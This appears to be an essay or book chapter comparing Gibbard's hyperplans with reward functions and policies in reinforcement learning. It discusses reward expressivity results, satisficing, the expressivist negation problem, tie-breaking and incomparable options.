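An obedience reward works for any hyperplan *p* on the states of a finite process with a discount factor below 1. The proof has three steps.

- A hyperplan permits at least one option in every state, so at least one policy complies with it. A compliant policy never receives −1, so its value is 0 in every state.
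- No reward is above 0, so no policy can do better than that. Therefore V∗(*s*) = 0 for every *s*.
- It follows that Q∗(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × 0, which is 0 if *a* is in *p*(*s*) and −1 if it isn't. So the best options in *s* are exactly those in *p*(*s*).

A policy is therefore optimal in every state if and only if it complies with the hyperplan. A policy can be optimal from Home without complying, because a traveller who would break the plan only at a place she never reaches also earns 0.

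The proof works for all 147 hyperplans for the journey, including the one that permits only the worst option at each place. So we learn nothing about a person's plan from being told that some reward function fits it. We also have to know the whole plan before we can write the rewards down. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar point about single policies. If rewards express a task whenever they make the desired deterministic policy optimal, then they can express every such task, and the question of what they can express is "rather trivial".

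Skalse and Abate prefer to judge rewards by whether they rank all policies correctly, since nobody can expect to find the optimal policy in a complex environment. Obedience rewards do poorly by this standard. They penalise walking (6 short) as much as going right at B (2 short), so an agent that hasn't yet learned to comply fully has no reason to avoid the worse mistake first.

Learning that a plan fits some rewards is more informative when the rewards are restricted. Suppose that going left or right at A and going left at B all lead to the beach, while waiting at A ends at a café, going right at B ends at a museum, and walking ends at a park. If rewards may depend only on where the trip ends, left and right at A must have the same value, so a plan has to permit both or neither. That leaves three of the seven possible sets of permitted acts at A, while all three remain possible at B. In eight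 of these nine combinations, the permitted acts at A and B determine how the bus compares with the train. The set at Home then depends only on whether walking is worse than the better ride, equally good or better, so three sets are possible there. In the ninth combination, the plan permits only waiting at A and only going right at B. This leaves open whether the café is better than the museum, so all seven sets are possible at Home. Therefore, 8 × 3 + 7 = 31 of the 147 hyperplans fit rewards that depend only on where the trip ends.

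One of the excluded plans permits going left at A but forbids going right because that path crosses someone's lawn. A defender of rewards for outcomes can reply that reaching the beach after crossing a lawn is a different outcome from just reaching the beach. But if an outcome may include everything the agent did on the way, the restriction disappears. Shakerinava and colleagues, for example, define an outcome as a sequence of events, and an event may depend on the action. So learning that a plan fits rewards for outcomes may or may not be informative, depending on how finely one may describe the outcomes.

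### Left at both junctions or right at both

Some views about what is permissible can't be expressed as a hyperplan for the states of a model. Suppose a driver passes two junctions and may keep left at both or right at both, but mustn't mix them. Of her four deterministic policies, only left–left and right–right are acceptable. A hyperplan that allows both of these has to permit both directions at each junction, so it also allows left–right and right–left.

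A hyperplan specifies the permitted options at each junction separately, so the policies that comply with it are all those that combine a permitted option at one junction with a permitted option at the other. Four policies form 15 non-empty sets, but there are only 3 × 3 = 9 hyperplans for the two junctions. No hyperplan corresponds to the set the driver wants, the set of the two mixed policies, or any of the four sets of three policies. The difference is much larger on the traveller's journey, where her 18 policies form 262,143 non-empty sets but there are only 147 hyperplans.

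One can repair the driver's plan by adding the earlier act to the circumstance. The second junction then becomes two circumstances, and the plan permits:

- left or right at the first junction;
- only left at the second junction after having gone left;
- only right at the second junction after having gone right.

Gibbard's own hyperplans do not need to be changed for this case, because each situation includes a whole world and so everything the driver has done in it. But the driver must remember which way she turned. Otherwise the two versions of the second junction are subjectively equivalent, and the plan must permit the same options in both.

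Adding the past doesn't help when neither act comes before the other. For example, a judge who will hear either Smith's case or Jones's might think she may be strict or lenient as long as she would treat both alike. She will hear only one of them, so neither case can be part of the other's history. A hyperplan that permits both strictness and leniency in each case also allows her to be strict if she hears Smith's case and lenient if she hears Jones's.

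### Which sets of policies rewards can pick out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study the same problem for rewards in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer who can convey a task to a learning agent only through rewards. The task may be a set of acceptable policies (any non-empty set of deterministic policies), an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The rewards must be Markov, so they can't depend on the history before the current step. The rewards capture a set of acceptable policies if all of those policies earn the same total from the start state and every other policy earns less.

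Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task in it that no Markov rewards capture. Their main example is the driver's problem with the labels at one junction swapped, so that the acceptable policies choose a different action in each of two states. Rewards fail because each act brings its own reward regardless of what the driver does at the other junction. Left–left and right–right together therefore earn as much as left–right and right–left together, so the first two can't both be better than the last two. In a larger example, keeping to one direction on a grid, only four policies are acceptable, but a hyperplan that permits all four directions in each of nine cells allows 4⁹ = 262,144.

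In their other example, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, and Alice accepts just one of them. Rewards can't distinguish the two from the start state, but a hyperplan can because it has an entry for every state. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) exclude such cases by assuming that preferring one policy to another means eventually preferring the outcomes it produces. This assumption is reasonable for someone who cares only about outcomes, but Gibbard needs hyperplans to represent opinions about states nobody will reach.

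If one instead requires that the acceptable policies, and only those, be optimal in every state, Markov rewards and hyperplans can capture exactly the same sets of policies. The policies that are optimal in every state are those that always choose an option with the highest Q∗, so they are the compliant policies of some hyperplan. Conversely, obedience rewards capture the compliant policies of any hyperplan, whatever the transition probabilities are. For sets of acceptable policies in general, by contrast, Abel and colleagues show that Alice may be able to capture a set in each of several environments but not with the same rewards in all of them.

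Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker demand, that every acceptable policy earn more than every unacceptable one. Suppose a driver can choose a toll road at each of two junctions but can afford at most one toll. Three of her four policies are acceptable. If she loses 1 for each toll, these earn 0, −1 and −1, and the unacceptable policy earns −2, so the weaker demand is met. The original demand can't be met, because if each toll on its own leaves the total unchanged, so do both together. A hyperplan for the two junctions can't single out the acceptable policies either, because it would have to permit the toll road at each junction, and so would permit taking both. A minimum total of −1 rules out only the unacceptable policy, which separate verdicts on each act can't do unless the circumstance includes what she has already paid.

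Abel and colleagues find suitable rewards using linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Their algorithm takes polynomial time and needs to compare the acceptable policies only with other policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. If no suitable rewards exist, the algorithm reports this.

They used the algorithm to estimate how often rewards succeed in small environments, most with four states and three actions. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, while varying features such as the number of states or the discount factor. Rewards failed to capture some of the sets in nearly every setting, so the problem isn't limited to artificial examples. Rewards succeeded more often under the weaker demand, and less often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.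 One would expect the last result from counting hyperplans. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, and so 3,240 pairs of policies. A pair can be the full set of policies compliant with a hyperplan only if the two policies differ in exactly one state, which is true of 324 pairs, or 10 per cent.

A second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from such rewards. The agent had to cross a small grid containing a fire, and it sometimes slipped sideways. Abel and colleagues counted only two policies as acceptable, both very cautious. With the rewards from their algorithm, the agent quickly learned one of the two. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a slightly different policy. So the designed rewards work when they exist, but Abel and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards contain a great deal of information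 about the answer.

In their 2026 paper, Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences between policies to its meaning. Shaping, for example, changes a goal's form but keeps its meaning. But they overstate the 2021 theorem by implying that every finite environment contains a set of policies that no Markov rewards capture. In an environment with a single state, a set of policies is a set of options, and obedience rewards capture it.

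Other formalisms can express some of the missing tasks. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, can express the requirement that the driver never changes sides. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this logic can order policies in ways that Markov rewards can't, but also that if the policies and the environment are deterministic, a formula can only sort the policies into two groups. That is enough to specify a set of acceptable policies, but not to order three policies. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) discusses convex reinforcement learning, which can score a policy by a more general function of how often it leads to each state. It is better than ordinary rewards at ordering policies, but if it considers only long-run frequencies, it can't order trajectories in every way.

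### Permitting options without maximising

Gibbard's definition doesn't require a hyperplan to permit only the best options. A planner may permit everything that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. If the traveller permits every option with an action value of at least 8, she permits the same options as before at Home and A, but also permits going right at B. A fixed threshold can be too high, though. With a threshold of 11, she permits nothing anywhere, so the result isn't a hyperplan. She needs a second rule for such cases, or a threshold relative to the best option available.

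Systems that recommend medical treatments often maximise survival because it is easy to measure, but this leaves out side effects and what the patient wants. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) therefore want a system to offer every treatment that is nearly as good for survival as the best one, so that the doctor and patient can choose between them. They prefer a proportional margin to a fixed one. A fixed margin of 5 percentage points would permit a treatment with an 85 per cent chance of survival when the best offers 90, but it would also permit one with a 5 per cent chance when the best offers 10, which would halve the patient's chance. A margin of a tenth of the best chance would require at least 81 per cent in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. With either kind of margin, small losses can add up over a series of choices.

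A planner may also rule out options for reasons other than their value. Suppose the traveller has promised not to go left at B. If she computes her values first and then removes any option that breaks the promise, she has no permitted option at B, because maximising has ruled out right and the promise rules out left. She has to apply the promise before she maximises. Going right is then her best permitted option at B, which makes the train worth 8, so at Home she permits only the bus.

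Constraints on a whole policy can also separate permissible policies from impermissible ones without maximising anything. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, uses several rewards and accepts every policy that earns at least a minimum of each. Suppose the driver earns one point for going left at the first junction and one for going right at the second. Left–left and right–right then earn one point each, left–right earns two, and right–left earns none. If the first reward is the number of points, with a minimum of 1, and the second is minus that number, with a minimum of −1, then of these four policies only left–left and right–right are accepted, which are the two she wants. Miura proves that some such combination exists for any set of deterministic policies, provided that policies with the same expected visits to every state and action are either all accepted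 or all rejected. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a driver who tosses a coin at each junction earns one point on average and passes both tests, although she mixes left and right half the time.

Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward function can't reproduce the ordering that such thresholds give, except when all policies pass or all fail. One threshold sorts policies into two classes, so a reward function that reproduced the ordering would have to give exactly two levels of expected total reward. But expected total reward changes gradually as a policy shifts probability from one option to another, so it can't get from one level to the other without taking the values in between. This result is about ordering all policies. A planner who uses a threshold to decide which options to permit in each state still gets a hyperplan, and obedience rewards still fit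 it.

Some planners put one goal strictly before another. Shakerinava and colleagues study preferences on which any chance of a disaster, however small, is worse than none. Such preferences violate continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which requires that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. No such gamble exists when the third outcome is a disaster. These preferences therefore can't be represented with one number for each outcome, but they can with two. The agent still maximises, but it compares safety first and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but takes the high reward when both routes are equally safe.

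Since obedience rewards fit every hyperplan, someone could insist that the traveller who keeps her promise is maximising too. A more natural way to include the promise in her rewards is to subtract a penalty for breaking it. A penalty of 1 is too small, because going left at B would still be worth 9 and going right only 8. A penalty of 3 is enough for this journey. But if going left were worth 20, the penalty would have to exceed 12, and with no limit on what going left could be worth, no finite penalty would always make her keep the promise.

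## Telling okay from required, and both from undecided

A hyperplan contains verdicts on maximally specific options, but people usually ask about coarser acts such as packing, which Holmes can do in many ways. People also often haven't made up their minds, while a hyperplan leaves no option undecided. To represent ordinary opinions, we therefore need a test for coarse acts and a way to represent indecision.

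### Tests for coarse acts

Suppose Holmes can pack the brown bag, the black bag or nothing, and can then walk to the station or take a cab. That gives him six options. The black bag is too heavy to carry far, so his plan permits only three of them:

- brown bag and walk;
- brown bag and cab;
- black bag and cab.

A coarse act corresponds to a set *X* of specific options, namely those that include it. In a situation *s*, a plan *p* gives the following verdicts:

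- *X* is required if every option in *p*(*s*) is in *X*;
- *X* is okay if at least one option in *p*(*s*) is in *X*;
- the plan rules out *X* if no option in *p*(*s*) is in *X*.

An act is required if every permitted option includes it, a test that Yalcin finds in Gibbard's model of Holmes. Packing is required because all three of Holmes's permitted options include it, even though he may choose any of the three. Packing the brown bag, packing the black bag, walking, and taking a cab are each okay but not required.

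Two acts can each be okay without being okay together. For example, Holmes is permitted to take the black bag and permitted to walk, but not to do both. If *X* and *Y* are each required, however, then doing both is required, because every permitted option includes each of them.

The test for "required" also has the awkward consequence that the plan requires Holmes to pack or burn down Baker Street, because he does one or the other whenever he packs. The philosopher Alf Ross raised this kind of puzzle about commands in 1941. A common defence is that the statement is true but misleading, because it suggests that Holmes may choose either, when the plan rules out the fire.

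Since *p*(*s*) always contains at least one option, whatever is required is also okay. For example, if every permitted option includes packing, then at least one does. If *p*(*s*) were empty, every act would count as required, including both packing and not packing, and no act would count as okay.

For the same reason, a hyperplan can't contain a dilemma in which two acts are both required but the agent can't do both. Every permitted option would have to include both acts, and no such option exists. Some philosophers think people do face dilemmas in which every option is wrong. Gibbard can reply that a plan that rules out everything is useless to someone who has to act. In the volume that contains Yalcin's chapter, Gibbard also agrees with Stephen Darwall and Howard Nye that an act isn't morally wrong if one has sufficient reason to do it. Anyone who accepts this, and thinks there is always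 sufficient reason to do at least one of the available acts, must deny that every option can be wrong.

### Three travellers who take the bus

Three travellers at Home have the same opinions about everything except the bus and the train. Una leaves open two hyperplans, one that permits only the bus and one that permits only the train, so she is undecided. Ida leaves open a single hyperplan that permits both, so she has decided that it doesn't matter which she takes. Beth also leaves open a single hyperplan, but hers permits only the bus.

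All three know they are at Home, so each accepts a sentence about what to do there if it is true on every hyperplan she leaves open, rejects it if it is false on all of them, and is otherwise undecided.

| Sentence | Una | Ida | Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking isn't okay | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The bus is okay | undecided | accepts | accepts |
| The train is okay | undecided | accepts | rejects |
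| The bus is required | undecided | rejects | accepts |
| Both rides are okay | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Exactly one ride is okay | accepts | rejects | accepts |

Una thinks that one of the rides would be a mistake, but she hasn't settled which. A more open-minded traveller would also leave open the hyperplan that permits both rides, and would be undecided about every sentence in the table except the one about walking.

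There are seven possible verdicts on the options at Home, one for each non-empty set of options. A traveller's state of opinion is a non-empty set of these verdicts, so there are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 possible states for Home alone. She has decided everything about Home in only seven of them.

No single hyperplan can replace Una's two. If we permit whatever at least one permits, we get {bus, train}, which is Ida's opinion. If we permit only what both permit, we get the empty set, which isn't a hyperplan. So when a set-valued policy lists the bus and the train, the reader needs to know whether someone has judged both okay or hasn't yet ruled either out.

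A deterministic policy that returns "bus" at Home fits all three travellers. Beth takes the bus because she thinks she has to, Ida takes it because she has to take something, and Una may take it because it leaves first and she has run out of time. A stochastic policy that returns each ride with probability one half doesn't fit Beth, but it fits Ida and Una, who might each toss a coin.

If we treat the deterministic policy as a hyperplan that permits a single option everywhere, it expresses Beth's opinion about Home. It also requires one of the turns at A, although left and right are both worth 10. Anyone who used it to grade a traveller's choices would count the other turn as an error.

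### Uncertainty between two value functions

Una resembles an agent who is uncertain between two value functions. Suppose one gives the bus 10 and the train 8, the other gives the bus 8 and the train 10, and both give walking 4. If we permit only the best options, the first value function gives a hyperplan that permits only the bus, and the second gives one that permits only the train. These are the two hyperplans Una leaves open.

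But the agent with two value functions can also weigh them by their probabilities. At even odds, each ride is worth 9 on average, so a plan to maximise the average permits both. If the first value function is 60 per cent likely, the bus is worth 9.2 and the train 8.8, so the plan permits only the bus. If walking were worth 9.5 under both value functions, then at even odds the agent should walk, though walking isn't the best option under either. As in the miners case, the agent can't work this out from the two hyperplans, because they contain neither the probabilities nor the sizes of the losses.

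At even odds, this agent agrees with Ida that both rides are okay given what she knows, and with Una that one of them is a mistake. Finding out which value function is correct before she leaves would get her 10 instead of 9, so she would give up as much as 1 to find out. If Ida permits both rides because each is certain to be worth 10, Ida has no reason to give up anything for that information.

Whether averaging makes sense depends on why the two value functions differ. If the traveller doesn't know which route has flooded, she is uncertain about a fact, and a single information-based hyperplan can cover her case. If she is torn between speed and scenery, she may already know all the facts, and in Gibbard's model she leaves open two hyperplans. To average the two value functions, she would have to decide how much scenery a gain in speed is worth. Doubling every number in the second value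 function doesn't change its hyperplan, but at even odds it raises the average to 13 for the bus and 14 for the train, so the two rides no longer tie.

### What it is to think that an act isn't wrong

Neither Una nor Ida thinks that taking the train is wrong, if "wrong" means that the plan rules it out. But only Ida thinks that it *isn't* wrong. Expressivists have had trouble explaining this difference, a difficulty known as the negation problem.

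Nicholas Unwin raised the problem in 1999, and Schroeder (2008) sharpened it in *How expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*. He considers the simple expressivist view that to think an act wrong is to disapprove of it. "She thinks that taking the train is wrong" has three places for a "not", but "she disapproves of taking the train" has only two.

| Opinion | On the simple view | On the hyperplans she leaves open |
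|---|---|---|
| She thinks taking the train is wrong | she disapproves of taking it | none permits the train |
| She doesn't think taking the train is wrong | she doesn't disapprove of taking it | at least one permits the train |
| She thinks taking the train isn't wrong | ? | all permit the train |
| She thinks not taking the train is wrong | she disapproves of not taking it | all permit only the train |

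Of the 127 states of opinion about Home, 7 include the opinion that taking the train is wrong. The other 120 lack that opinion, and 15 of them include the opinion that taking the train isn't wrong. Only one of those 15 also includes the opinion that not taking it is wrong.

Schroeder proves that the missing entry can't be disapproval of something else. Suppose that thinking that taking the train isn't wrong is disapproving of some act *x*. This state has to conflict with disapproval of taking the train. Two beliefs conflict when their contents are inconsistent, and so do two intentions. If disapproval works the same way, *x* must be incompatible with taking the train. By the same reasoning, thinking that *not* taking the train isn't wrong is disapproving of some act *y* that is incompatible with not taking it. Anyone who does *x* therefore doesn't take the train, and anyone who does *y* does,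 so *x* and *y* are incompatible and it is inconsistent to disapprove of both. But Ida thinks that neither taking the train nor not taking it is wrong, and her opinion is consistent.

Expressivists have therefore added a second attitude, tolerance, and say that Ida tolerates taking the train. Schroeder accepts that this fills the gap in the table but asks why one can't consistently disapprove of an act and tolerate it. The standard examples of conflicting states of mind involve the same attitude to inconsistent contents, such as believing that grass is green and believing that it isn't. Disapproval and tolerance, however, are different attitudes to the same act. Schroeder thinks that if expressivists simply declare that the two attitudes conflict, they assume what they have to explain.

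Mabrito (2018), in *Does Contrary-Forming Predicate Negation Solve the Negation Problem?*, points out that two people don't necessarily disagree just because nobody could be in both of their states at once. Marie can't both have a headache and not have one, but if she has a headache and Angela doesn't, they don't disagree about anything. Two people do disagree if one thinks that stealing is wrong and the other thinks that it isn't. Mabrito uses this against Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who propose that being "unopposed" to stealing is a positive state that excludes being opposed to it, just as being unpleasant is more than not being pleasant. Even if they are right, they still have to show that someone who is unopposed disagrees with someone who is opposed.

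#### Gibbard's answer and Schroeder's two charges

Gibbard answers by looking at which hyperplans a person leaves open. Someone who thinks taking the train is wrong rules out every hyperplan that permits it, while someone who thinks it isn't wrong rules out all the others. At Home, the first thought leaves three of the seven possible verdicts and the second leaves the other four. No hyperplan fits both thoughts, so they are inconsistent. To permit the train is to disagree with ruling it out, and Gibbard treats this kind of disagreement with a state of mind as basic.

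Schroeder raises two objections to this answer. The first is that it fails even as a way of keeping track of opinions. He reads Gibbard as saying that a hyperplanner can't permit both an act and its omission. On that reading, a hyperplanner could permit just one option at Home: the bus, the train or walking. Permitting the train would mean ruling out everything else. Thinking that the train isn't wrong would then be the same as thinking that not taking it is wrong, and Ida's opinion would be impossible.

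Yalcin rejects this reading, and so does Silk (2015) in *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist*. Schroeder says that Gibbard can't allow ties because Gibbard needs to show that normative words pick out natural properties. Silk doesn't see why that would rule out ties. If the plan permits two quite different acts, the natural property they share could be that of being one or the other.

Some people hold views that leave no room for acts that are merely okay. Schwartz and Hom (2014), in *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism*, describe a strict utilitarian who thinks that an act is required if it maximises welfare and forbidden if it doesn't. For such a person, "not required" amounts to "forbidden". But if the bus and the train tie for maximising welfare, the utilitarian has to require both, which no hyperplan can do.

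Schroeder's other charge is more serious, and it doesn't depend on how one reads Gibbard on ties. Even if the thought that taking the train isn't wrong leaves open exactly the hyperplans that the opposite thought excludes, this tells us only which states of mind the thought has to conflict with, not what the thought is or why it conflicts with them. This is hard to explain because Beth and Ida may both decide to take the bus, so their decisions don't conflict, yet Beth thinks taking the train is wrong and Ida thinks it isn't.

 

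Silk adds that rejecting a requirement doesn't always mean permitting the alternative. Someone may disagree with requiring a friend to marry because she thinks people should take no view of other people's marriages. She has made up her mind, but she hasn't decided it is okay for the friend to stay single. Gibbard could say he means a kind of disagreement that excludes such neutrality, but then he has to explain what kind that is.

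Schroeder's own solution adds structure to the attitude. To think that an act is wrong is to be for blaming people for it, and to think that it isn't wrong is to be for *not* blaming people for it. The sentence now has a third place for "not", and the two opinions conflict because they are the same attitude with inconsistent contents. Schwartz and Hom think that the missing structure is a hidden quantifier in words such as "required". The test for coarse acts makes such a quantifier explicit: an act is required if *every* permitted option includes it, and not required if *some* permitted option doesn't. This distinguishes the opinions in the table, but we still have to say what it is to permit an option.

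#### Explaining permission by preference

In 2006, James Dreier proposed allowing hyperplanners to be indifferent but not undecided. He then had to distinguish the two states without saying that an indifferent person *believes* the options are equally good, since that would explain a normative opinion as a belief. As Silk reports, Dreier counts someone as indifferent between two options if she prefers neither to the other and both compare in the same way with every third option. If she prefers neither but some third option compares differently with them, she is undecided. For example, someone might have no preference between a doughnut and either ten or eleven jellybeans, but prefer eleven jellybeans to ten. She is then undecided between the doughnut and ten jellybeans.

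This definition misclassifies Una if she has only three options. She prefers neither ride to the other and prefers both to walking, so she counts as indifferent. Adding more options may help. If she prefers the bus with a free coffee to the bus alone, but doesn't prefer it to the train, she counts as undecided. Dreier relies on people having enough preferences of this kind. Silk objects that asking someone about an extra option may lead her to form a new preference, in which case her answer doesn't show whether she was indifferent or undecided before.

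Silk starts instead from weak preference, the attitude of preferring one thing at least as much as another. A person requires an act if all of her most preferred alternatives include it, and permits it if at least one does. Ida weakly prefers each ride to the other, so both are at the top of her ranking and she permits both. These tests are the same as those for coarse acts, except that they use the top of a ranking in place of *p*(*s*). Silk says that a person who weakly prefers neither option to the other treats them as incomparable, which he distinguishes from being undecided.

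On this account, requiring an act and permitting its omission are inconsistent because no ranking can have the act in all of its top alternatives and lack it in some of them. Silk explains both attitudes in terms of a single attitude, preference, and hopes to leave the rest to decision theory, which already studies what makes preferences coherent. But Mabrito's point about headaches applies here too. The fact that nobody can have both rankings at once doesn't show that two people with different rankings disagree. Silk acknowledges that an expressivist still has to show that incoherent preferences are inconsistent in the right way.

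The link with preference is also a problem for planners who don't maximise. The traveller who permits everything worth at least 8 permits going right at B, although she prefers going left. By Silk's test, however, she permits only going left. Silk allows rankings that don't measure how good things are, so one could put both turns at the top of her ranking, but it would then no longer show what she prefers in the ordinary sense.

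The negation problem arises only for those who want to explain what it is to judge an act okay without treating the judgment as a belief. Someone who derives a hyperplan from action values doesn't face it, because "The train has the highest value" and its negation are both ordinary statements about the model.

### Deciding on one okay act

Suppose Ida, who thinks both rides are okay, decides to take the bus. She now has a decision as well as an opinion about what is okay, and Yalcin argues that a single set of hyperplans can't represent both. In his example, he is walking over to a couch and decides to start with his left foot, but he doesn't think he ought to, because the right foot would have done just as well.

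One can check this for Ida by trying the possible sets. If she leaves open only the hyperplan that permits both rides, the model omits her decision. If she leaves open only the one that permits just the bus, the model represents her as thinking the bus is required, which is Beth's opinion. If she leaves open both hyperplans, the model represents her as undecided about whether the train is okay, but she has settled that.

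Yalcin concludes that the model needs one set of hyperplans for what a person judges okay and another for what she has decided to do. In Ida's case, the first set contains the hyperplan that permits both rides, and the second contains one that permits only the bus. If a hyperplan permits exactly one option at each decision point, its restriction to the journey is a deterministic policy. So a hyperplan and a policy can represent a traveller who has settled both what is okay and what to do. If she does only what she thinks okay, the policy complies with the hyperplan.

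Gibbard uses Buridan's ass, the donkey in the fable that starves between two equally good bales of hay, to illustrate the difference between not choosing an option and ruling it out. A wiser ass would pick one bale out of indifference without rejecting the other. Yalcin is surprised that the explanation involves preference, since planning was supposed to be a separate state of mind. He also thinks that appealing to preference doesn't solve the problem. It may explain how Ida's opinion differs from Beth's, but Ida has still decided to take the bus without thinking it required.

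Yalcin suspects that the phrase "thinking what to do" is ambiguous. It can mean deciding which act to perform or judging what is *to be done*, as when someone tells a housekeeper that the house is to be cleaned. If Gibbard means the first, he explains normative judgment in terms of something else, but Ida is a counterexample. If he means the second, Ida is no problem, but the explanation already contains a normative judgment.

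Gibbard's reply to Scanlon's *Reasons and decisions* (2006) explains ought-judgments by what one requires of oneself rather than by what one decides to do. This gives the right result for Ida, who has decided to take the bus but doesn't require it of herself. But "require" sounds like a normative word, so the reply avoids the counterexample but explains less. Yalcin doesn't rely much on the passage, because the qualifications Gibbard had in mind concerned other people's choices and divided minds rather than ties. Yalcin finds conflicting tendencies in Gibbard's writings and leaves open whether Gibbard takes judging and deciding to be the same state.

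People can also judge that they ought to do something and not decide to do it. *Is Gibbard a Realist?* raises this objection and points out that weakness of will would be impossible if they couldn't. Gibbard's example is someone who thinks he ought to defy a bully but gives in. Gibbard says this person is of more than one mind, and that the part of him that gave in doesn't accept that he ought to defy the bully. Yalcin suggests that Gibbard could model this with a separate set of hyperplans for each part of the mind.

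That wouldn't be a natural description of Ida, whose decision to take the bus fits with her opinion that the train is okay. If we use a hyperplan to represent a person's judgments and a policy to represent their decisions, we can describe both people without saying that either has a divided mind. Ida's policy complies with her hyperplan, while the policy of the man who gives in to the bully violates his. Gibbard would deny that this man fully accepts the hyperplan, because he thinks anyone who accepts with his whole mind that he ought to defy the bully now will do so if he can.

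## Choosing among several okay acts when they tie or cannot be compared

Ida's hyperplan permits both the bus and the train, but she can take only one, so she needs some other way to choose between them. This is harmless for Ida because the rides are exactly equally good. But people also permit two options because they can't rank them, and then a series of okay choices can leave them worse off than when they started.

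### Picking

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew the standard distinction in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). By the definition Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, a person chooses when differences in her preferences determine which option she takes, and picks when her preferences are symmetrical. A shopper who wants soup and sees several identical tins has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take one rather than another, so she picks. *The Concept of Picking* adds that when reasons do not narrow the options to one, the agent has to rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons. The shopper, for example, may take whichever tin her hand happens to be near. Picking in this sense differs from following a hunch and from using a formal lottery such as a coin toss.

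Buridan's ass starves because it won't pick between two bales of hay. A sensible hyperplan permits either bale but rules out staying put, so the ass violates it by waiting for a reason to prefer one bale. To pick a bale, the ass needs only a reason to prefer eating to starving.

### Tie-breaking as a second function

One can write a tie-breaking rule as a function *t* that takes any non-empty set of options and returns one member of it. Combining it with a hyperplan *p* gives a deterministic policy:

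π(*s*) = *t*(*p*(*s*))

The policy complies with the hyperplan because *t* can return only options that *p* permits. On the traveller's journey, breaking the ties in different ways gives the four compliant policies.

Because *t* depends only on the set, it returns the same act whenever the same set comes up. This happens to help the driver who wanted to keep left at both junctions or right at both, but whose hyperplan permitted mixing them. If *t* returns left from {left, right}, she keeps left at both junctions, and if it returns right, she keeps right at both. She could mix them only with a rule that also depends on the junction.

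Programs often contain a tie-breaking rule that nobody decided on. Python's max and NumPy's argmax both return the first maximum they find. If a programmer lists the values at Home as bus 10, train 10 and walk 4, the program takes the bus every time, but it would take the train every time if she listed the train first. A record of a thousand bus trips would look just like Beth's, although Beth thinks the bus is required and the programmer only typed "bus" first. Someone who inferred a hyperplan from the record would wrongly conclude that the train isn't okay. The programmer can prevent this by storing the whole set of best options and applying *t* as a separate step.

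Rounding can destroy a tie before *t* is applied. In the usual binary floating-point format, 0.1 + 0.2 evaluates to slightly more than 0.3. If the train brings rewards of 0.1 and then 0.2, while the bus brings 0.3 at once, the program treats the train as the only best option. The hyperplan then wrongly omits the bus, and no tie-breaking rule can restore it.

### The small-improvement argument

If the train came with a free coffee, Ida would have a reason to choose the train, since the rides are otherwise equally good. Any improvement, however small, breaks a tie. But for some pairs of options, a small improvement to one doesn't decide between them.

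Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, discusses a choice between a career as a clarinettist and a career in law. Suppose Nell has a place on a clarinet course (A) and could have one on a law course (B). Let A− be the same clarinet course with an extra £100 fee. Nell thinks that neither A nor B is better. If they were equally good, the fee would make A− worse than B. But £100 is too little to decide her choice of career, so she doesn't think B is better than A− either. Therefore A and B aren't equally good, and since neither is better, they are incomparable.

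This is the small-improvement argument, which philosophers associate with Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang. Silk gives an example in which a parent can save only one of two children. The parent would rather save the first child and get a free box of tissues than save that child without the tissues, but the offer of tissues wouldn't settle which child to save.

The argument shows only that none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equally good) holds. Chang thinks there is a fourth, which she calls parity. A hyperplan permits both courses whether they are on a par or incomparable. On another interpretation, which Gustafsson describes as standard, Nell's preferences are indeterminate rather than incomplete. Several hyperplans could then represent her, as with Una, who was undecided between the rides. If the courses are incomparable, a single hyperplan that permits both is enough. So a hyperplanner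 can have options she can't rank even though she has no open questions.

It also seems wrong to pick a career the way one picks a tin of soup. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* treats this as a feature of hard cases, in which there are reasons for each option but weighing them doesn't settle the choice. Ullmann-Margalit argues in *Opting* that standard decision theory works mainly for medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones each need separate treatment. A hyperplan doesn't distinguish the choice of a career from the choice of a tin, since it permits both options in each case.

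### Finding incomparable options in a hyperplan

One can't tell from the menu {A, B} alone whether a plan permits both courses because they tie or because they are incomparable. But a full hyperplan covers every menu Nell might face, so one can tell from what it permits on the other menus.

| Available options | Okay if A and B tie | Okay if B is incomparable with A and A− |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | A, B |
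| A−, B | B | A−, B |
| A, A− | A | A |
| A, A−, B | A, B | A, B |

No assignment of a single value to each outcome produces the verdicts in the last column. To prove this, suppose that every course has a value *v* that stays the same from menu to menu, and that the plan permits exactly the options with the highest value.

1. The plan permits both options from {A, B}, so *v*(A) = *v*(B).
2. It permits both options from {A−, B}, so *v*(A−) = *v*(B).
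3. Therefore *v*(A) = *v*(A−), and all three courses have the same value.
4. The plan would then have to permit A− from {A, A−, B}, but it doesn't.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell make the same argument using pizza. Someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No utility function (an assignment of one number to each outcome) can represent preferences with this structure.

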